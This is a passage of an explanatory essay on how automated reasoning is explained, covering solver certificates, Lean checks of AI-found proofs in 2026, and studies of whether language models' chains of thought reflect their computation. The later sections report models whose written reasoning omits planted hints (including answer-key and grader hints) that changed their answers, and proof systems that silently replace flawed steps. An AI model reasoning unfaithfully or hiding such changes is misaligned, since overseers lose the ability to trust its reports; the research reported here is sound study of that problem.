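Deleting lines makes the remaining steps harder, because they then depend on more premises. If the program had to delete every intermediate conclusion, only a set of conflicting constraints would remain.

#### Speed and size

Bleukx and colleagues tested the method on 100 scheduling problems, 100 Sudoku puzzles, each with a wrong entry, and 102 constraint models to which they had added an error. On the scheduling problems and Sudokus, trimming without minimisation was about 100 times as fast as the best earlier method. Even their slowest variant was at least ten times as fast as that method on every set. The earlier method ran out of memory or exceeded its one-hour limit on 29 of the 102 faulty models.

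The table gives the average number of steps in an explanation, followed by the average number of user constraints in its hardest step. The last row covers only the 73 faulty models that every method could explain.

| Problems | Trimming only | Trimming and global minimisation | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 24.3 steps, 2.7 constraints | 2.2 steps, 1.0 constraint | 2.1 steps, 1.0 constraint |
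| Sudoku | 85.9 steps, 7.5 constraints | 62.6 steps, 3.4 constraints | 37.2 steps, 1.2 constraints |
| Faulty models | 11.5 steps, 3.5 constraints | 8.6 steps, 2.0 constraints | 7.3 steps, 1.4 constraints |

Much of a solver's proof can be irrelevant to a person. In the scheduling problems, the original proofs contained an average of 148 derived clauses, but an explanation needed about two steps. The benefit was much smaller for Sudoku. A 63-step explanation is long for anyone who only wants to know why a puzzle has no solution, and the earlier method could often find easier facts that were not in the solver's proof.

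After minimisation, the steps no longer describe how the solver reached its answer, because the program may have chosen different premises. As with the elimination proofs for ontologies, this matters only to someone debugging the solver.

Bleukx and colleagues measured the difficulty of the explanations by counting steps and constraints, and did not test them on readers. But the logic experts the Dresden group interviewed disagreed about whether many easy steps are better than a few hard ones. Each schedule had only 25 tasks, because the earlier method could not handle larger problems.

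The format excludes some steps that people would find natural, because each conclusion must be about a single variable. An explanation of the conflict between parcels 417 and 418 could not include the step that either both fly or neither does. It would have to use a fact about one parcel, such as "parcel 417 flies" (line 5 of the certificate). Bleukx and colleagues suggest that extra variables could make explanations shorter, but how to present those variables to users is still an open question.

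## Machine-checked proofs and written papers in the AI mathematics of 2026

A solver's certificate is a list of clauses, few of which match anything a person would think about the problem. Lean proofs can come closer to ordinary mathematics because their writers can use standard definitions and name intermediate results. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct. Mathematicians adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has checked. In 2026 AI systems solved many famous open problems, often producing both a paper for people and a Lean version of the proof for the checker.

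### A theorem in Lean and in English

A short example from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves that the order of two statements joined by "and" makes no difference. With simplified comments, it looks like this:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h            -- assume p ∧ q, and call this assumption h
  apply And.intro    -- to prove q ∧ p, prove q and p separately
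  · exact h.right    -- q is the right half of h
  · exact h.left     -- p is the left half of h
```

The first line, up to the `:=`, is the statement, and the rest is the proof. Let p be "parcel 417 flies" and q be "parcel 418 flies". In English the proof is:

> Suppose 417 and 418 both fly. Then 418 flies, and 417 flies, so 418 and 417 both fly.

The four indented lines are instructions called tactics. Lean follows them to build a complete derivation, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. After each tactic, Lean can display what has been established so far and what remains to be proved.

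A writer could replace all four lines with the single tactic `grind`, which searches for a proof automatically. The kernel's check would be just as strict, but a reader would learn nothing from the file about why the theorem holds. How much a reader can learn from a Lean file therefore depends on how its author wrote it.

### What a successful check covers

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, recommends four questions for anyone who hears that Lean has checked a proof: does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper, does the code compile, does it use only the accepted axioms, and does a second checking program also accept the proof?

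Computers can answer the last three, though sometimes only with a lot of computing power. Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile them, so he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Searching a file for `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, is much easier, but someone still has to do it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that one `sorry` in a minor result lets through everything that depends on it.

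The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd.) Lean accepted the proof, which exploited a bug in the kernel. An outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too, because of an unrelated bug. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that his team pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

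Lean now comes with four additional checkers, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that its checking method never accepts a contradiction, assuming that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. In November, Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had obtained from Anthropic's models. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. That was too long for anyone to check by reading, and Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that the community used con-leche.

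The question about the statement is harder to hand to a computer. Buzzard gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement looks right but is false, because ℕ in Lean includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No correct checker would accept a proof of it, so the author would eventually notice. A mistake that leaves the statement true is more dangerous. If the author excluded zero but typed `n = 3` instead of `n ≥ 3`, Lean could accept a valid proof that covers only one exponent.

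A person who knows Lean can catch that in one line. But modern theorems may need thousands of lines of definitions just to state them. Axiom, a startup, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right, since a badly garbled version would probably be false.

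Simple carelessness is also a problem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's questions. Six checkers accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena, but none of these three did.

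This is weak evidence that formal proofs are more reliable. All three papers failed because of one mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single mistake in a random manuscript would more likely than not have been in one of those anyway. A better argument is that Lean would have rejected any proof that needed the wrong sign, whereas a written argument can continue past a false step.

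A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. In around 38 of the 290 cases with code, or about one in eight, the Lean file doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean files covered more than they do.

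A Lean proof and a written proof of the same theorem may use different arguments. In September OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In the first, a system is given a correctly stated theorem and must find any Lean proof of it, using the written proof as a guide. In the second, it must translate the written argument step by step. A system can succeed at the first task by repairing or replacing a bad step without reporting the change, so its success does not show whether the written proof is correct.

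Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing one paper with one file, and their practical point doesn't depend on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see little doubt that the Navier-Stokes result is correct, though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible and write that many of the pairs in the October release diverge "in subtle or significant ways". So the Lean proof is good evidence for the theorem, but the paper could still contain a mistake.

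### Checked, but not yet understood

The October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. After her first look, she told him that the paper read as if its author were "on psychedelics" and that it named earlier results without explaining their use.

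Like the kernel, a person can check each step of a proof without understanding why it works. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow recalls that in 1985 his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten proof of what became a well-known lemma. Fortnow worked on it for many hours, until he believed he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He really understood the lemma only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

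Reading the Lean file instead rarely helps, because it has to include so much that a paper leaves unsaid. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow considers a theorem about randomised algorithms whose proof he admires because it comes down to a single formula. The formula uses only the simplest operations on strings of bits, so a computer can evaluate it in a reasonable time. Fortnow never mentioned this on paper and calls it "painfully obviously true", but proving it in Lean is very complicated.

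Some of the extra detail is worth having. The same proof needs nᵏ × 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input. If k is 2, this fails for n = 2, 3 and 4, so short inputs need separate treatment, which people usually skip. An auditor would want to see that case, but a student trying to grasp the main idea would be better off without it.

### Simpler proofs within days

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how quickly people can start to close this gap. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the version of the solver's problem in which every clause has three alternatives. It held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems with n variables. In late October OpenAI released an AI-found algorithm that takes at most

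2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. Here O(…) hides a constant factor. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, and the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI also published a Lean proof. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who cites the stronger one is relying on the written argument.

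Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. They did not try for the best bound and did not need to, because any exponent that grows more slowly than n is enough. Fortnow, who had not verified the original, recommends O'Donnell's version to people who want to understand the result. In November, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument for a general audience in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, following a graduate-level exposition. None of these writers needed to worry much about whether the theorem was true, so they could leave things out.

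The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture followed a similar course. The conjecture is that if a polynomial of degree d in yes-or-no variables always has a value between 0 and 1, and that value varies by more than a negligible amount, then at least one variable has a substantial influence on it. The threshold for "substantial" depends on d but not on the number of variables. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove the conjecture in the autumn of 2026, showing that some variable has an influence of at least roughly 1/d⁶.

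Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis cared about the conjecture because of what it implies for quantum computers, as Aaronson explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after consulting its input T times. Its probability of answering yes is then a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the input. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, fix its value in the polynomial, and repeat. The conjecture implies that once no influential bit is left, the polynomial is almost constant, so the computer can determine the answer. For most inputs, this takes only polynomially more lookups than the quantum algorithm needs.

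That explanation omits every calculation, so a checker could not verify it. But it lets a reader see why a fact about polynomials limits quantum computers, and that the argument covers only yes-or-no questions and most inputs, not all. The Lean certificate did not prevent some people from misunderstanding this scope. Aaronson complains that a computer scientist told a large online audience that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead, when the theorem rules out only one kind of advantage, which Aaronson had already conjectured did not exist.

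Aaronson had not yet understood the new proof when he wrote about it. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had already gone through and understood it. Four computer scientists had also written an exposition, which he recommends for the details.

### How the model found the proof

A proof, whether in a paper or a Lean file, explains why a theorem holds but not how the model found the proof. The search may have involved failed attempts, lucky guesses or an idea from somebody else's paper, and the finished proof leaves these out. If an explanation must be faithful to the computation that produced the answer, a correct proof could still fail to explain the AI's reasoning at all.

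This is irrelevant to whether the theorem is true, but it matters for other questions. Avigad and colleagues report that the Navier-Stokes announcement angered mathematicians partly because of concerns about how OpenAI had obtained the result and who deserved credit for the ideas. Lean cannot settle that dispute. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much the startup's own software contributed to the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and how much the Claude model did, and this cannot be determined from the proof.

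The order of work also varies. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Axiom's system translates a problem into Lean and develops the proof there, and mathematicians then add a written explanation. The Lean proof is at least what the system produced, while the prose comes from people who did not find the argument. When a system writes a paper first and a Lean version afterwards, the Lean proof may not be the argument the system originally produced.

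### What mathematicians want from a proof

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because a person could hardly find one without it. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution for years, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI will break this connection between solving and understanding by producing true-or-false verdicts without the insight, and faster than anyone can work through them.

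Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of understanding and valid proof have always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in the same way. This is a fair answer to the objection that one person must understand the whole of a proof, but it is less convincing on the worry about pace, because the classification took decades and OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in a day.

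Another argument for the formal proof as the better record is that no mathematician can personally verify every result they use, a problem that Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". With Lean, strangers can prove different parts of a theorem and combine them without vouching for each other. AI has also made formal verification affordable for individuals. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he verifies his own papers and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model.

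Avigad and colleagues, all experienced Lean users, want nearly all of mathematics to have a formal version eventually, because a good formal library would let people test generalisations, find connections between fields and improve old definitions. Catching errors has little to do with it. But they doubt that hastily generated code will bring these benefits. An AI company, for example, produced a Lean proof of results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. The results were not in doubt, so the proof could only have added code for people to use. The mathematicians already working on a formal version found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than starting again, and they threw it away.

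The medallists and the advocates of Lean disagree less than one might expect, because both would be dissatisfied with a correct proof that nobody can learn from. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that even the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its October release called it "the beginning, not the completion".

### A written proof with a Lean proof behind it

If the written paper is easier to read and the Lean proof is easier to trust, a reader might do best with both. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that keeps the written proof on the page and uses a Lean proof to make it interactive. One theorem in the paper is that x² − 1 is never prime if x is a whole number greater than 2, because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) and both factors are greater than 1.

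A reader moves a slider to choose a value for x, and every step of the proof appears with that value filled in. At x = 5 the result is 24, or 4 × 6. At x = 2 the result is 3, which is prime, and the interface marks the steps that no longer hold. The first factor is then 1, which is why the theorem requires x to be greater than 2. Clicking on a statement shows which earlier steps it depends on and which later steps use it.

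To build this, a language model first writes a Lean proof that follows the written one as closely as possible. The software runs the Lean proof on the chosen value and records what Lean has established after each step. A second model writes sentence templates, and the software fills in their blanks with values from Lean. The arithmetic therefore comes from the formal proof, but a model decides which parts of it go in which sentence.

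Sixteen computer science students each studied one pair of theorems with the new interface and another pair with a written proof and the chatbot Gemini, which came with ready-made prompts for things like worked examples. They had 15 minutes for each pair and later answered questions from memory. Half used the new interface first.

| Measure | Explorable proof | Written proof and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
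| Average correctness of answers (0 to 3) | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Answers that referred to specific steps | 38% | 11% |
| Steps placed correctly when reordering a shuffled proof | 59.0% | 63.9% |
| Students who preferred it | 13 | 3 |

The differences in the first two rows and in preference were significant, but the difference in reordering was not (p = .689). An instructor who did not know which tool the students had used compared their descriptions of the proofs in pairs, and preferred the one written after using the explorable proof in 77.5% of comparisons for one task and 90% for the other. In one example from Kambhamettu and colleagues, the instructor chose the description with more algebra because it was more precise, so part of this advantage may reflect how students wrote rather than how much they understood.

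Unlike most of the experiments with ontologies and robots, this one found a clear benefit in what people could do, not only in what they liked. It doesn't show that the benefit came from Lean. The students looked at an average of 10.8 examples in the interface but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions, and the speed of the slider may have mattered more than the source of its numbers. Kambhamettu and colleagues reply that the formal proof made such speed possible, but an ordinary program could probably have done the same for arithmetic this simple. The experiment also had no group with only the written proof and didn't test what the students remembered later.

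The proofs were also short. The method depends on the written and Lean proofs following the same steps. The software correctly recovered 19 of 22 dependencies between statements in one of the study's proofs. Outside the study, Kambhamettu and colleagues tried the theorem that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n. The written proof factors the expression into (n + 1)(n − 1), but the model's Lean proof replaced n with 2k + 1. Both proofs are valid, but the values from one don't fit the sentences of the other. The researchers warn that readers may too readily believe a wrong calculation in such an interface because there is a formal proof behind it.

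## Whether a language model's written reasoning reflects its computation

A finished proof doesn't show how the model found it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's chain of thought can mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. The text can look like a record of that process because the model writes it before its answer and it reads like a person working through a problem.

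### How the model uses what it writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model takes in all the text so far, performs a fixed series of calculations and outputs one token. The program adds this token to the end of the text, and the model starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

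where S₀ is the user's question, M is the model and ⊕ means "add to the end". One round allows only a limited amount of calculation, so a hard problem needs many rounds, and the text is the only thing that carries results from one round to the next. (In practice, programs store some of the model's internal numbers to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the text.)

Levy and colleagues compare a language model's written reasoning to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. Each time, you can read the board and add one word. You would probably write down intermediate results but not the mental arithmetic behind them, and you might use abbreviations that only you understand. You would need the words on the board to reach your answer, but somebody watching could misread them.

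Their other example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number can be calculated from the ones before it. A program that writes them down one by one uses the 14 to work out the 42, but the list doesn't include the rule for getting from one number to the next. Another program could work out two numbers per round and write down only the second. A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. Its list would start 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, but it would still get the right answer.

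Levy and colleagues therefore think of a chain of thought as stored working state, not as a message to a reader. The six-line record for parcel 417 describes steps the program has already taken, whereas stored state only has to contain what the next step needs. This explains how the text can help cause an answer without fully or accurately describing how the model reached it. It doesn't show that real models give words private meanings, and Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human writing may incline models to use words in their ordinary sense.

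Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, goes further and calls a model's written reasoning "mumblings". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that his laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, and that the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that such findings, especially those from small models, may not apply to leading models.

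Most users never see a reasoning model's raw chain of thought, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish it. When OpenAI's model solved a famous geometry problem in 2026, the company released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A reader of such a summary has to trust both that it matches the original chain of thought and that the original reflects the model's computation.

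### Planting a hint

If a model's written reasoning were a complete account of how it reached its answer, it would mention everything that affected the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this by comparing similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature. One such feature was an answer suggested by a supposed expert, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The features changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* criticizes how people use these results but accepts that they rule out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

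Later researchers turned this into a standard test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Young reports that when Yanda Chen and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young's own study covers 12 open-weight models and 498 exam questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young then used two automated methods to judge the reasoning. One used Claude Sonnet 4, and the other used a keyword search, followed by a panel of three models when the search found nothing.

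| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
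| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The judges disagree most on cases involving the professor's opinion. The keyword search counted any mention of that opinion, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A text that mentions the opinion but argues for the same answer on other grounds could therefore pass the keyword search and fail Claude's test. A figure such as "70% faithful" thus depends on the judge as well as the model.

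The models also differ widely. The next table gives Claude's verdicts for eight of them, and then a rougher count of how often words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning and in the final answer shown to the user.

| Model | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Keywords in reasoning | Keywords in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
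| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Someone who reads only the final answer would usually miss the hint's influence, even with the models whose reasoning acknowledges it most often. Model size explains little of the variation in how often hints are acknowledged. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B are the same size, but QwQ acknowledged hints in only 56.3% of cases.

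DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Acknowledgement also varies with the kind of hint. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

A model choosing among four options can also pick the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method, reduces this problem in its hint test by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint.

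Similar failures also happen without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes models that were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. They sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The most likely explanation is that the model leaned towards yes for some other reason and produced an argument to fit.

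### Cutting and corrupting the text

Hint tests check whether the written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, while other tests check whether the reasoning influences the answer at all. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a large model of the time by cutting its reasoning short, rewording it, replacing it with rows of dots, or inserting a mistake.

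On one question, the model's written reasoning clearly affected its answer. The question was what percentage of a population own at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

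The written reasoning often had less effect on the answers. The scores below measure how much the answers changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short at different points or added mistakes to it. A score of 0 means the answers never changed.

| Task | Cutting | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
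| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On easy science questions, the model would nearly always have given the same answer without its reasoning. Dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come just from extra computation. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words. The result with dots does not hold for every model, though. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 New York University study in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

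Tests like these measure how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines the measure and notes that, in the model family Lanham and colleagues tested, a medium-sized model scored as more faithful than both smaller and larger ones. A more capable model may score low because it can answer without writing anything down. Its text could still describe its computation correctly, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can be faithful.

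#### Which steps matter

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to single steps. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, cut off the reasoning after that step, asked the model for its answer, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. A step's score is the average size of the two changes. If altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 80% in the first test and from 40% to 20% in the second, the step scores (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15.

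Steps that scored 0.005 or less counted as decorative. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its work. In one example, the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

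Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely unchanged, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. So the content of some steps matters, which counts against the idea that any text would work equally well. However, Zhao and colleagues may overestimate the share of decorative steps, because they ask for the answer immediately after each step. A calculation that the model needs only much later can therefore score close to zero.

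Similar-looking steps in a model's written reasoning can differ in how much they affect its answer, which can make it hard for a reader to tell which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) defined a step's importance as how much it changes the probability that the model will reach its final answer. They estimated this by having the model finish the problem 50 times from each point in its reasoning. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability did not change. A later, similar remark that the error might be in the coordinates of point A led the model to a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

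Only about 2% of the steps from a small Qwen model clearly changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps from the text. On a standard score for finding rare items, the best of them reached about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models that Du and colleagues trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. So even the trained models could tell little from the wording of a correct solution about which steps had changed the probability.

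The remaining 98% of steps were not useless, since, as Du and colleagues point out, a step can be logically necessary and still score zero if the model would almost certainly have written something equivalent anyway. This also explains why their figure differs so much from that of Zhao and colleagues, who changed a step's content instead of letting the model write it again.

Their method also exposes a weakness in hint tests. On questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute, 58% of the model's responses contained at least one step that mattered. When the prompt suggested a verdict, only 15% did. In the other 85%, the outcome was practically settled before the reasoning began. Such a response passes the hint test if it mentions the suggestion, even though none of its steps affected the answer.

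### What the prompt still reveals once the text is known

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, looked for a definition that does not depend on a particular hint. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, and require three things of a faithful text:

- Sufficiency: the text leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: once the text is known, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer.
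- Necessity: changing the text changes the answer.

Completeness corresponds to a quantity called conditional mutual information:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and an event that is certain has 0. The formula is the uncertainty left after reading the text alone minus the uncertainty left after reading both the text and the prompt.

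Suppose a language model decides whether to hold each of 100 parcels. The forms are identical except that 50 senders live in the north and 50 in the south. For every parcel the model writes "This contains a lithium battery, so I need to consider the risk." It then holds 45 of the northern parcels and 5 of the southern ones. Because the text is always the same and half of the parcels are held, a reader who has only the text has 1 bit of uncertainty about each decision. A reader who also knows the sender's region can predict the decision correctly 90% of the time, which leaves about 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.53 bits, so the region affects the decision in a way that the text doesn't capture. If the model had also stated each sender's region, the text would already contain that information and the difference would be zero.

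A result of zero does not guarantee a useful explanation. If the model held every parcel, the result would be zero whatever the text said, because knowing the region could not help predict the decision. The result would also be zero if the model wrote "parcel" for northern senders and "package" for southern ones, because the word would indicate the region. Hardly any reader would notice this.

Real prompts vary in too many ways for a count like this, so Jia and colleagues use approximations. One blocks the model's access to the prompt while it produces the answer and measures how much the answer changes. Another measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the text. They checked their measures on two models, one of which acknowledged hints in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. The measures based on uncertainty and sensitivity ranked the two models as expected,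 but one based on blocking access to the text ranked them in the wrong order. This is a weak check, because with only two models, a measure that ranked at random would be right half the time.

### Is an omission the same as a false account?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests treat every omission as unfaithfulness. No text of reasonable length can include everything that affected the model's calculations, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

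Zaman and Srivastava repeated the usual test on three small models, and at least 80% of the texts failed it because they did not mention the hint. They then replaced the failed texts with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. In those cases, the text had helped to produce the answer. They also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through the text from the part that bypasses it, and found that some of the hint's influence passed through texts that never mentioned it.

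This could happen if a hint gradually biases the reasoning, a possibility that *Thought Branches* (2025) also raises. Suppose the sender's postcode makes a model slightly more likely to write about dangers. The model mentions the battery and the flight, then decides to hold the parcel. For a sender with a different postcode, it would have written about the sturdy packaging and let the parcel go. In both cases the written reasoning leads to the decision. A developer would correctly conclude from the text that the model uses its reasoning, but the sender would not learn about the postcode, the one thing they would have good reason to contest.

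Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They generated many texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For one model and the hint about a professor, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 texts. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the figure would be about that high if each text had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, and a user normally sees only one text. For hints in tags or in visual markings, generating more texts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

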